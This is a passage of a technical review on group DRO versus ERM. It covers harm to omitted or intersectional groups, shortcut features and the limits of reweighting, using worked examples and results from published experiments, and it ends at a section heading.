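The proposition compares the classifiers that ERM and group DRO would pick from a fixed set of candidates. ERM goes by average risk over the whole population, and group DRO by worst-group risk over the listed groups. There are four premises:

- There are at least two groups, which do not overlap and together include everyone.
- Every group makes up more than 0% of the population.
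- Some candidate actually reaches the lowest average risk, and some candidate reaches the lowest worst-group risk. This rules out a technical case in which candidates get ever closer to a limit that none of them reaches.
- The developers leave one group off group DRO's list, so errors on its members have no effect on the choice.

Under these premises, there is at least one group whose omission has at least one of these consequences:

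1. ERM's classifier is already optimal for the remaining groups, meaning that no candidate has a lower worst-group risk over them.
2. Some classifier that is optimal for the remaining groups has a higher risk on the omitted group than ERM's classifier has.

Under consequence 1, group DRO cannot improve on ERM by its own measure, and an omitted group that ERM served badly may well stay badly served. Consequence 2 is the harmful one. It refers to "some" optimal classifier because several may tie, and training could produce any of them.

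Gourabathina and colleagues call this an existence result. It guarantees that at least one such group exists, but not that every omitted group is harmed, and it doesn't quantify the harm. It also concerns true risks over the population, so it doesn't account for small samples and overfitting, which made a large difference in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

### Why some group's risk has to rise

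The proof starts from the fact that any classifier whose group risks differ from those of ERM's classifier must have a higher risk on at least one group. Otherwise, its risk would be lower on at least one group and no higher on any other. Its average risk would then be lower than that of ERM's classifier, because every group counts towards the average. But ERM's classifier has the lowest average risk by definition. In the terminology of *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), ERM's classifier is Pareto optimal, meaning that lowering one group's risk requires raising another's.

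Suppose we run group DRO with every group on the list, and let M be the lowest worst-group risk it can reach. If the resulting classifier differs from ERM's, some group has a higher risk than it had under ERM. If we then remove that group from the list and run group DRO again, the lowest worst-group risk over the list either stays at M or falls, because the maximum is over fewer groups.

- If it stays at M, the classifier from the full list is still optimal for the shorter list. That classifier is worse for the omitted group than ERM's, which is consequence 2.
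- If it falls below M, every listed group has a risk below M. The omitted group must then have a risk of at least M, because no classifier can get all the groups below M. Under ERM its risk was lower than M, so it is worse off, which is again consequence 2.

If group DRO with the full list instead has the same group risks as ERM, the proof omits the group on which ERM has the lowest risk. Either ERM's classifier remains optimal for the other groups, which is consequence 1, or another classifier does better on them. By similar reasoning, that other classifier must have a higher risk on the omitted group.

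The reasoning about M also applies to groups other than the one the proof selects. Whenever omitting a group lets group DRO bring the risks of all the others below M, the omitted group becomes the worst-off group, with a risk of at least M. That risk may still be lower than the group's risk under ERM.

A separate problem arises when classifiers tie on the known groups. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) proposes a rule of "no unnecessary harm", under which developers consider only classifiers where no group's risk can be lowered without raising another's. Developers can check this only for known groups. Two classifiers may have identical risks on every known group but very different risks on the omitted one, and the rule gives no reason to choose the one that is better for the omitted group.

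### An example with three groups

Suppose groups A, B and C are equally large and there are three candidate classifiers, with these error rates:

| Classifier | A | B | C | Average | Worst of A and B | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 16.7% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 22% | 22% | 25% | 23.0% | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 24% | 24% | 12% | 20.0% | 24% | 24% |

ERM picks classifier 1, which has the lowest average error. Group DRO on A and B alone picks classifier 2, and group DRO on all three groups picks classifier 3. The error rate for C is therefore 10% under ERM, 25% under group DRO on A and B alone, and 12% under group DRO on all three groups.

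Omitting C accounts for 13 points of its 15-point rise. The other 2 points come from group DRO even when C is on the list, because improving B makes results worse for some other group. The proposition does not separate these two effects, because it compares the omitted group only with ERM.

Worst-group accuracy would not reveal the harm to C, even in an audit of all three groups. Under ERM, the worst group is B, with an error rate of 30%. After training on A and B, the worst group is C, with an error rate of 25%. Worst-group accuracy therefore rises from 70% to 75%, although C's error rate more than doubles.

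The result depends on which group the developers leave out:

| Omitted group | Classifier picked | Its error rate under ERM | When omitted | When all groups are listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10% | 24% | 24% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 25% | 12% |

Omitting A makes no difference, because group DRO would have picked classifier 3 anyway. Omitting B leads to consequence 1, because classifier 1 is already the best for A and C. B keeps the 30% error rate it had under ERM, even though it was the group that most needed help.

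An omitted group can also benefit. Suppose there are only two candidate classifiers. The first has error rates of 5%, 30% and 15% on groups A, B and C, and the second has 22%, 22% and 10%. ERM selects the first because its average error is lower (16.7% against 18%). Group DRO on A and B selects the second because its worst error on those two groups is lower (22% against 30%), and this reduces C's error rate from 15% to 10%. Such a benefit is plausible if C's errors have the same cause as B's. For example, if a classifier misses illness in both groups because it relies on the same shortcut, training that discourages the shortcut for B will also help C.

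### An experiment with opposed shortcuts

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested the harmful case on artificial data. They created between one and four known groups of 1,000 examples each, plus an unknown group of 100, 200 or 300 examples. Each example has seven features and a yes-or-no label. Five features are stable, meaning they have the same relationship to the label in every group. The label includes random noise, so a classifier that made perfect use of the stable features alone would be right about 84% of the time.

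The other two features are shortcuts. In every known group, the first is negatively correlated with the label and the second is positively correlated with it. These correlations are reversed in the unknown group, so a classifier that learns the known groups' pattern will tend to make errors there.

They trained simple linear classifiers with ERM, group DRO and their own method, MARLA, and averaged three runs. Group DRO had the unknown group's examples in its data but gave their loss a weight of zero. With one known group and a size ratio of 0.3, accuracy on the unknown group was 85.1% under ERM and 44.8% under group DRO. The table shows how many percentage points lower it was under group DRO in each setting:

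| Known groups | Size ratio 0.1 | Size ratio 0.2 | Size ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1 | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 40.1 | 25.8 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 22.3 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 22.2 |

The unknown group did worse under group DRO in all twelve settings, but with four known groups and a ratio of 0.1, the drop was 6.0 ± 6.3 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The harm was greater when the unknown group was larger, because ERM gives a group influence in proportion to its size. With one known group and a ratio of 0.3, the unknown group is 23% of the data, so errors on it add substantially to the loss ERM minimizes. With four known groups and a ratio of 0.1, it is only 2.4% of the data, and ERM's accuracy on it was 66.2%. Group DRO's accuracy on the unknown group stayed between 42% and 60% throughout, close to random guessing. Omitting a very small group therefore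 does less harm, because ERM's accuracy on it is already low.

The experiment confirms that the harm can be large, but its design makes harm very likely. The shortcuts conflict by design, and all the known groups share one pattern, so including more of them adds no information about the unknown group. If the known groups had differed in their shortcuts, group DRO would have favored the stable features, which work for every group.

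The zero weight on the unknown group's examples matters even more. With a single known group, the maximum risk over known groups is that group's risk, so group DRO is the same as ordinary training on that group alone. The 40.3-point fall is then caused by ignoring the unknown group's examples, not by the robust objective. Even with several known groups, most of the fall probably has the same cause, because those groups are similar.

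Results from Lokhande and colleagues help to separate the effect of lost data from that of the robust objective. They kept group labels for about 10% of the training examples, chosen at random, and ran group DRO on those examples alone. They compared it with ERM on all the examples and with group DRO on all the examples with full labels. CMNIST consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green, and Adult is a modified dataset of incomes. These are the accuracies on the minority group, in per cent:

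| Dataset | ERM, all examples | Group DRO, labelled 10% | Group DRO, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 44 | 83 |
| CMNIST | 13 | 36 | 50 |
| Adult | 68 | 67 | 82 |
| CelebA | 45 | 40 | 80 |

Discarding examples lowered group DRO's accuracy on the minority group in every dataset, by 39 points on Waterbirds and 14 on CMNIST. The robust objective more than made up for this drop on CMNIST, but not on Waterbirds. One likely reason is that the labelled part of Waterbirds had only 5 minority images, compared with 276 in CMNIST's. The groups given to group DRO included these minority groups, so the results show the effect of discarding data rather than of omitting a group.

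Developers can often avoid the zero weight by putting all patients who do not fit the listed groups, or have no recorded race, in a group called "other" and including that group in the maximum. The objective then covers every patient, although combining these patients may hide differences among them.

### When every person is in a known group

The proposition does not apply directly to grouping by a single attribute, because it requires an omitted group that does not overlap with any listed group, and single-attribute groups normally cover everyone. But training on race can still harm a group defined by both race and sex, because group DRO does not account for how errors are distributed within each race.

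Suppose white patients are 70% of the population and Black patients 30%, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. Leave the labels aside for simplicity. Here are the error rates of three possible classifiers:

| Classifier | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | All white | All Black | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
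| 2 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 0% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 16.5% |

Between classifiers 1 and 2, ERM picks classifier 1 because its average error rate is lower. Group DRO on race picks classifier 2 because it lowers the error rate of the worse-off race from 30% to 20%. Judging by the developers' records, the training has worked because it has removed the gap between the races, but the error rate of the worst-off combination has risen from 30% to 40%. If the developers had also recorded sex, group DRO on the four combinations of race and sex would pick classifier 1.

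Group DRO harms white women, who belong to the group with the lower error rate under ERM. The white group's risk could rise to 20% without affecting the group DRO objective. White women account for more than all of that increase, because the error rate for white men falls from 10% to 0%.

Training can also harm part of the group it is meant to help. Given a choice between classifiers 1 and 3, ERM again picks classifier 1, and group DRO on race picks classifier 3. The error rate for Black patients falls from 30% to 20%, but for Black women it rises from 30% to 40%. The overall rate for Black patients still falls because the improvement for Black men outweighs the increase in errors for Black women.

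The mixture bound limits this harm. A subgroup that makes up half of a known group can have at most twice that group's error rate, and both examples reach this limit. If training had reduced the error rates for both races to 15%, no combination here could have exceeded the original 30%. In contrast, the error rate of a group outside the objective could reach 100% without affecting the risks that group DRO measures.

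The fact about ERM from the start of the proof does apply to combinations, because it holds for any division of the population into groups, including unrecorded ones. If group DRO on race changes the error rates of the four combinations, at least one of them must have a higher error rate than under ERM. The same is true of group DRO on all four, so this alone is not an argument against using only race. Real networks also fall short of the lowest possible average risk, so a different training method could improve every group.

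### Side effects on a second attribute

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when developers know about only one of two shortcuts. Its dataset, UrbanCars, contains images of cars to be classified as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. Each image also has an urban or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of images, and neither matches in 0.25%.

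They gave group DRO labels for the background but not for the object, both in training and in choosing the stopping point. Every image was in a known group, as in single-attribute training. These are the accuracies for each kind of mismatch, in per cent, calculated from the reported gaps:

| Mismatch | ERM | Group DRO, background labels | Group DRO, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 83.2 | 91.8 | 80.7 |
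| Object only | 86.5 | 69.1 | 88.0 |
| Both | 29.3 | 39.5 | 75.2 |

Training on background labels lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 17 points when only the object was mismatched. The paper compares this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. Training on object labels alone roughly doubled the accuracy gap for mismatched backgrounds.

Group DRO permits this because of the 95% match. A classifier that used only the object would be right on 95% of the images in each group formed from the car type and the background. It would therefore do well on every known group, whereas a classifier that relied on the background would fail on the groups where the background is mismatched.

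But the worst-off combination, where both are mismatched, improved by about 10 points. So one combination was harmed, although the highest error rate did not rise as it does in the numerical examples. Labels for both shortcuts gave a much larger improvement. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) also reports that group DRO with group labels in training and validation reached 80.5% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, against 20.0% for ERM.

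Evidence about demographic attributes comes mostly from studies of methods that reduce differences between groups' rates rather than the worst group's risk. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) applied 11 such methods to five tabular datasets about income, reoffending, credit default and the use of health care, using four types of model and three measures of fairness. Each method corrected for one attribute, such as sex, and the study measured how the gap on another, such as race, changed.

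On average, the gap on the other attribute widened in 57.5% of scenarios, not far above the 50% expected if the side effects were equally likely to go either way. But the share varied widely by method, from 22.5% to 88.3%. For the three methods with the most frequent side effects, the widening was large and statistically significant in more than 60% of scenarios. Reweighting, which gives each combination of group and label its own fixed weight, is the closest of the 11 methods to group DRO. It widened the gap in 49.2% of scenarios, and the effect was large and significant in only 2.5%.

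With one of the worst-performing methods, correcting for sex can widen a gap by race. When the classifier is uncertain about someone, this method gives a favourable decision if the person is in the disadvantaged group and an unfavourable one otherwise. Chen and colleagues point out that white women and non-white men are especially likely to be borderline cases, because each has one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute. Correcting for sex therefore gives more white women favourable decisions and more non-white men unfavourable ones, which increases the difference between the races.

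Side effects were also less frequent when people advantaged on one attribute tended to be advantaged on the other. If the two attributes always coincide, correcting one corrects both. Across ten combinations of dataset and attribute, the correlation between this overlap and the frequency of side effects was −0.64. But the overlap was weak in every dataset, and two health datasets with almost identical overlap had quite different results, so overlap cannot fully explain how often side effects occur.

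Later methods tend to have smaller side effects. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found that five newer methods or variants, including its own, had negative effects of no more than 5% on the attribute they ignored, much smaller than those of two methods that generate artificial training examples. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a case in which a 21.05% improvement in fairness by age came with a deterioration of only 1.85% on a second attribute. Gourabathina and colleagues found that even Group DRO, with race as the only known attribute, was far more accurate than ERM on the worst combination in CheXpert.

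## Why the choice of groups decides whether reweighting works

Group DRO on one attribute can improve performance on a combination of attributes, worsen it or leave it unchanged, depending largely on how the groups divide the data. If a classifier fails on Black women because it relies on a shortcut, reweighting helps only when the groups separate the examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails.

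Reweighting means changing how much each known group counts in training, as group DRO does. Resampling, a simpler method, draws from every group equally often. Both methods treat all examples in a group alike, so the makeup of each group stays the same.

An example is "matched" if the shortcut points to its correct label and "mismatched" if it points to the wrong one. The matched share of the reweighted data is a weighted average of the groups' matched shares, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. If a yes-or-no shortcut's two values are equally common, the shortcut carries no information about the label only when exactly half of the examples are matched. Reweighting can therefore remove that information only if at least one group is no more than 50% matched. Grouping by both the shortcut and the label always meets this condition, because each group is then entirely matched or entirely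 mismatched.

In the X-ray example, a chest drain could be a shortcut. Doctors insert drains to treat some lung conditions, so a classifier could learn to use a visible drain as a sign of illness and miss ill patients who have not yet been treated. Suppose a drain is visible in 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, whatever their race. Reweighting the four groups of race and label cannot change these percentages, so the drain remains just as useful to the classifier.

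### Groups that no weights can fix

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, use the term "imperfect partition" for groups that cannot be mixed in any proportions to give data free of the shortcut. Their example has two groups of equal size, with a shortcut and a label that each take the values 0 and 1:

| Shortcut | Label | Group 1 | Group 2 |
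|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |

Both groups are 75% matched, so every mixture of them is too. Suppose group 1 has weight w and group 2 has weight 1 − w. The probability that the label is 1 is then:

- 0.5 + 0.5w when the shortcut is 1
- 0.5w when the shortcut is 0

The difference is 50 percentage points for every w. Increasing group 2's weight gives more weight to examples with shortcut 1 and label 0, which contradict the shortcut, but it gives twice as much additional weight to examples with shortcut 0 and label 0, which support it. Nothing would lead group DRO to change the weights either, because a classifier that used only the shortcut would be 75% accurate on both groups.

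Zhou and colleagues then built an imperfect partition of CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which few men are blond:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 65,487 | 1,387 |
| Blond men | 0 | 1,387 |
| Dark-haired women | 22,880 | 48,749 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 0 |

More weight on group 2 helps blond men, but it also increases the weight on the group's tens of thousands of women, all of whom have dark hair. This partition is less strict than the first example, because a weight of about 69% on group 2 would make blond hair equally common among men and women, at about 8%. Group DRO still failed on it, as the results below show. It chooses weights by loss, so it may not settle on a mixture that breaks the link between gender and hair color, and even in that mixture blond men would make up less than 2% of the data. Reweighting therefore needs a suitable mixture to exist,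 but that alone does not ensure it will work.

### Weighting examples within groups

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues proposed group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), which weights examples as well as groups. From time to time during training, it sorts the examples in each group by loss and gives extra weight to those with the highest losses. The fraction that gets extra weight is smaller in larger groups, because the aim there is to pick out the few examples the model handles badly.

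With the CelebA settings, the hardest 3.4% of group 1 and the hardest 7.1% of group 2 get ten times their normal weight within the group. Blond men are 2.7% of group 2, so all of them can get the extra weight while the great majority of the dark-haired women in their group do not.

The 2021 experiments also used MultiNLI, the sentence pairs described earlier, and tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Clean" groups are combinations of the shortcut and the label, and the test always used these groups.

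| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, imperfect groups | GC-DRO, imperfect groups | Group DRO, clean groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 | 86.1 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 69.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| Tweets | 34.3 | 35.2 | 48.4 | 56.0 |

With imperfect groups, group DRO performed almost the same as ERM. GC-DRO recovered most of the lost accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI, and over half of it on the tweets.

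Zhou and colleagues designed the CelebA and MultiNLI partitions to cause conflict, but the tweets are a more natural case. The imperfect groups of tweets were four varieties of English, which a separate classifier had inferred from the text. About 60% of the tweets in African American English are labeled "abusive", compared with 18% of those in White-aligned English. Weighting whole dialects changes how many tweets in each dialect the classifier trains on, but 60% of the African American English tweets are still labeled "abusive". Reweighting groups defined only by a demographic attribute therefore cannot weaken the link between that attribute and the label.

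GC-DRO had lower average accuracy on CelebA than group DRO with the same imperfect groups (89.3% against 95.8%). Zhou and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with clean groups. Developers who lack an attribute altogether could not do this, so they would probably get worse results.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) addresses a different weakness of fixed groups. A few examples may not represent a small group well, and reweighting only repeats those examples. The paper's extension of group DRO also prepares the classifier for examples slightly different from those in the data, by letting each one move a limited distance in the network's internal features. The limit is proportional to 1/√n for a group of n examples, so it is ten times larger for a group of 100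 than for a group of 10,000. The groups still combine the shortcut with the label, so the method still requires knowing the shortcut.

### Choosing groups by the gap or by its cause

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing groups that show a performance gap, and training on them, can fail even when the gap is real.

A chest X-ray classifier that worked better for one sex inspired their study. Balancing men and women in the training data had not closed the gap. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifier used as shortcuts. These objects appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. When researchers balanced the test data for them, the classifier performed equally well on both sexes.

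Alloula and colleagues reproduced this structure in four datasets. Each has a shortcut, A, and a second attribute, S, which is not itself a shortcut:

| Dataset | Label | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even or odd digit | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Sex | Smiling |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

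In training, the shortcut A matches the label in 95% of examples with S = 0 and 80% of those with S = 1. In the test data, all eight combinations of label, A and S are equally common, so A carries no information about the label. ERM did much worse on the test data than on validation data that resembled the training data. On CheXpert, for example, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 65.9%. There were also gaps between the S groups, so developers who could see only S and the label might well have decided to train on S.

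Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with four methods and up to 15 groupings. Besides group DRO and resampling, they tested DomainInd, which gives each group its own output layer, and CFair, which trains a network's features to look alike across groups. The table shows results for the two reweighting methods, averaged over the four datasets. All figures measure accuracy on the two S groups, whatever groups the training used.

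| Groups in training | Lowest accuracy across S groups | Gap between S groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| S | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| S and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| A | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| A and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| A, S and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Training on A and the label halved the gap between S groups without using S, and adding S reduced the gap further. Training on S was no better than training on random groups. The drop from 70.5% to 69.4% is smaller than the variation between runs, so this table alone is weak evidence of harm. But across all four methods and four datasets, grouping by S reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The paper reports no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two experiments unexplained. The largest loss was 0.14, for CFair on MNIST, on a scale where 0.5 is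 guessing and 1 is perfect.

Grouping by A alone failed for the reweighting methods for the same reason that grouping tweets by dialect failed. At each value of A, 87.5% of the examples have the same label, and changing the group weights doesn't change that share. DomainInd and CFair generally did best with groups based on A alone, because they treat each group separately and need examples of both labels in each one. The right grouping therefore depends on both the method and the shortcut.

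Small mistakes in the groups mattered much less than choosing the wrong attribute. Performance fell noticeably only when more than 10% of the assignments to groups defined by A and the label were wrong. With half of them wrong, the lowest accuracy across S groups was 74.1%, still above ERM's. Splitting each group in two at random also made little difference.

### Measuring how close the weights can get

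To explain these results, Alloula and colleagues calculated how closely each grouping's reweighted training data could resemble the test data. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The smallest divergence that reweighting could reach was:

- 0.527 for S alone, the same as with no reweighting
- 0.113 for A and the label
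- 0 for A, S and the label

The eight combinations come in pairs of equal size, so four kinds of example are enough to check these figures:

| Kind of example | Training data | Equal weights on groups of A and label | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, matched | 47.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
| S = 0, mismatched | 2.5% | 10.0% | 25% |
| S = 1, matched | 40.0% | 22.9% | 25% |
| S = 1, mismatched | 10.0% | 40.0% | 25% |

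For each kind, take the natural logarithm of its share of the test data divided by its share of the training data. Then average the four logarithms, since each kind is a quarter of the test data:

0.25 × [ln(25/47.5) + ln(25/2.5) + ln(25/40) + ln(25/10)]
= 0.25 × (−0.642 + 2.303 − 0.470 + 0.916)
= 0.527

The same calculation on the reweighted column gives 0.113. The paper's formula has the two distributions in the opposite order, KL(reweighted training || test), which would give 0.344 for the original data, but its printed figures match the order used here, KL(test || reweighted training). The three groupings rank the same way in either order.

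Grouping by S can't reduce the divergence because the S groups are 95% and 80% matched, so any mixture of them is at least 80% matched. Grouping by A and the label brings the overall matched share down to 50%, but the share is 73% when S = 0 and 36% when S = 1. A classifier that sees both attributes can therefore still use A to predict the label. Only grouping by S, A and the label together removes this remaining link between A and the label.

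The smallest possible divergence correlated strongly with performance on the test data, with absolute coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97 across the datasets and the two reweighting methods. This is good evidence that A and the label were the right things to group by, but weaker evidence for the exact measure of divergence. Most groupings had a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between these two clusters.

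The theoretical bound behind the measure is also loose. It states that the test error is at most the training error plus √(divergence/2). A divergence of 0.527 allows the error to rise by 51 percentage points, which rules out very little on a yes-or-no task, and a divergence of 0.113 allows a rise of 24 points.

### How far these results apply

Alloula and colleagues selected and altered real data to fit their planned proportions, which left only 3,225 images for CheXpert. They studied only one kind of bias, a shortcut that stops working in deployment. A classifier can also do badly on a group because the group has few examples, because an illness looks different in its members, or because doctors label its images differently. To calculate the divergence, developers need to know A, S and the makeup of the test population, and the developers in the X-ray example might know none of these.

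Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers who do not know the cause of a performance gap may do better not to reweight, but this may be too cautious for data with rare classes. Their datasets had equal numbers of each label, so grouping by label had no benefit. In a hospital where few patients are ill, grouping by race and label also gives more weight to ill patients, which could help ill Black women even if the shortcut is unrelated to race.

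Reweighting can also have little effect for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues varied one subgroup's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the final stage of training included any. A skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when that stage included none of them.

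The distance between subgroups in the model's internal features was a better predictor of which subgroups would benefit from more data than few examples in the original training data, low initial accuracy, or an unequal mix of labels. These three common explanations were not reliable predictors. If two subgroups have nearly the same internal features once the label is taken into account, training on one helps the model nearly as much on the other. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer is retrained. Developers can use this distance to decide which data to collect, but they need some examples with subgroup labels to measure it.

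### Several shortcuts, one of them labelled

Real images often contain several shortcuts, and developers may have labels for only one. In Li and colleagues' UrbanCars experiments, group DRO with background labels lowered accuracy on images where only the object beside the car was mismatched. The object matches the car in 95% of images in every known group, so reweighting the groups cannot make it less useful as a shortcut.

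Three other methods had the same problem. DI is the method that Alloula and colleagues call DomainInd. SUBG discards examples until all the groups are equally large, and DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced data. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when only the unlabelled shortcut was mismatched:

| Method | Object mismatched, background labelled | Background mismatched, object labelled |
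|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.3 | 15.4 |
| Group DRO | 26.9 | 31.4 |
| DI | 27.0 | 36.1 |
| SUBG | 36.4 | 60.2 |
| DFR | 13.6 | 19.1 |

Every method did worse than ERM in both columns. SUBG's large drops may partly reflect the amount of data it discards.

Li and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the unlabelled shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains it differently, using a simple linear model in which a cue that points to the correct label with probability p has a score of ln(p/(1 − p)). The classifier adds the scores of cues that point to the correct label, subtracts the others, and is right if the total is positive.

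Suppose the car itself points to the correct label 90% of the time, for a score of 2.2, and that the background and the object do so 95% of the time, for scores of 2.9 each. Now suppose training removes the background as a shortcut. In this model, equal weights on the groups of background and label would do so. The totals for images where the car points to the correct label are:

| Mismatch | Both shortcuts in use | Background removed |
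|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Background only | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Object only | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both | −3.7 | −0.7 |

When only the object is mismatched, the classifier goes from right to wrong because the background score no longer cancels out the object's score. The object's score is 2.9 throughout, so the classifier gives the object no more weight than before.

The worst total rises from −3.7 to −0.7, and in this model worst-group accuracy can never fall when training removes another shortcut. Developers could leave the object shortcut alone if the car pointed to the correct label 96% of the time. The car's score would then be 3.2, more than the object's 2.9, so removing the background would make every total positive. These results assume that the cues are independent once the label is known, so they do not rule out cases like the earlier example, in which group DRO on race raised the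 highest error rate from 30% to 40%.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed with the model. One used photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, and trained on edited images to remove either or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Shortcut removed | Only the watermark mismatched | Only the background mismatched | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
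| Background | 93.5 | – | 93.4 |
| Watermark | – | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

The harm can be much larger when many shortcuts remain. In a test with eight shortcuts, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were mismatched.

Complete labels may not be enough for group DRO when there are several shortcuts. In a cat-versus-dog task with four shortcuts, each matching the label 95% of the time, group DRO reached only 34.4% worst-group accuracy, while training on images edited to randomize all four shortcuts reached 70.9%. The chance that all four are mismatched in the same image is 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000. With only 8,000 training images, that group probably had no examples to reweight.

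Editing images also avoids the need to label each one, although developers must still know which kinds of shortcut to edit. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate output layer for each kind of edit and learns how to combine the layers. On UrbanCars, its accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the background was mismatched, 2.7 when the object was, and 5.9 when both were. This approach is much harder to apply to an unrecorded demographic attribute, because developers would have to change, for example, how a patient's sex appears in an X-ray without changing the signs of illness.

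Inferring groups from a classifier's mistakes can favour one shortcut over another. On UrbanCars, an ordinary network's predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time after one pass through the training data, but with the object only 60.6% of the time. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues saw one shortcut favoured over the other with Just Train Twice, which relies on a first model's mistakes. When they stopped the first model after one pass, the drop in accuracy for mismatched backgrounds shrank from 15.3 to 8.1 points, but the drop for mismatched objects grew from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, the background drop grew to 23.3 points and the object drop shrank to 5.3.

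Some newer methods try to discourage all shortcuts without identifying them. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. They warn that removing a weak shortcut may leave a classifier more dependent on a strong one. Their method first trains a model with a penalty for confident mistakes. It then trains a second model to learn from the first, while randomly masking parts of the second model's attention, which determines which parts of the input it uses. This improved accuracy on images and text with altered shortcuts, but the researchers tested only shortcuts they had chosen in advance.

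That limitation is common. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that such tests can confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, but not that it uses meaningful features instead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods on one shortcut at a time, although it notes that several can be active together. A method can therefore do well in such a comparison and still make a classifier worse for people affected by an unlabelled shortcut.

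## Experiments that train on one attribute and test on combinations

Gourabathina and colleagues tested on four real datasets whether training with one attribute helps on combinations. They hid recorded attributes during development and restored them for the test. Group DRO with one known attribute beat ERM on the worst group by a wide margin on both datasets where they tried it. On chest X-rays, however, balancing the labels gives the same improvement without any demographic records.

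### The datasets and their groups

| Dataset | Prediction | Known attribute | Groups in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Whether a chest X-ray is abnormal | Race or sex | 12 (three race categories × sex × label) |
| MIMIC-IV | Whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Race or sex | 10 (five race categories × sex) |
| GRACE | Whether a patient with a heart attack or unstable angina dies in hospital | Age or sex | 4 (under 65 or older × sex) |
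| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Black, LGBTQ or Muslim | 16 (eight identities × label) |

CheXpert most closely matches the running example. When race is known, the test splits each of the six known groups into men and women, and when sex is known, it splits each of the four known groups by race. Every X-ray belongs to a known group in both cases, so group DRO leaves none out.

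MIMIC-IV contains hospital records of 431,231 patients, and GRACE contains records of 22,404 heart patients. The researchers list both readmission and death as outcomes for MIMIC-IV, but the accuracies they report are consistent with predicting readmission, since only 2% of the patients died. The classifier's inputs exclude race and sex. The test groups in both datasets combine two demographic attributes but are not split by label, which makes the results much harder to interpret.

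*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, defines the CivilComments groups by whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. With "Black" as the known identity, the developers divide comments into four groups by whether they are toxic and whether they mention Black people. The test covers comments about each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White).

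Group DRO uses the known attribute both in training and in choosing the model. Most of the other methods use it only to choose settings and a stopping point. One of these, classifier re-training (CRT), trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains its last layer with the labels balanced. Another, Evidential Alignment, corrects a trained model using estimates of its uncertainty. MARLA, the researchers' own method, adjusts the last layer to correct the model's typical mistakes.

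### Worst-group accuracy with one known attribute

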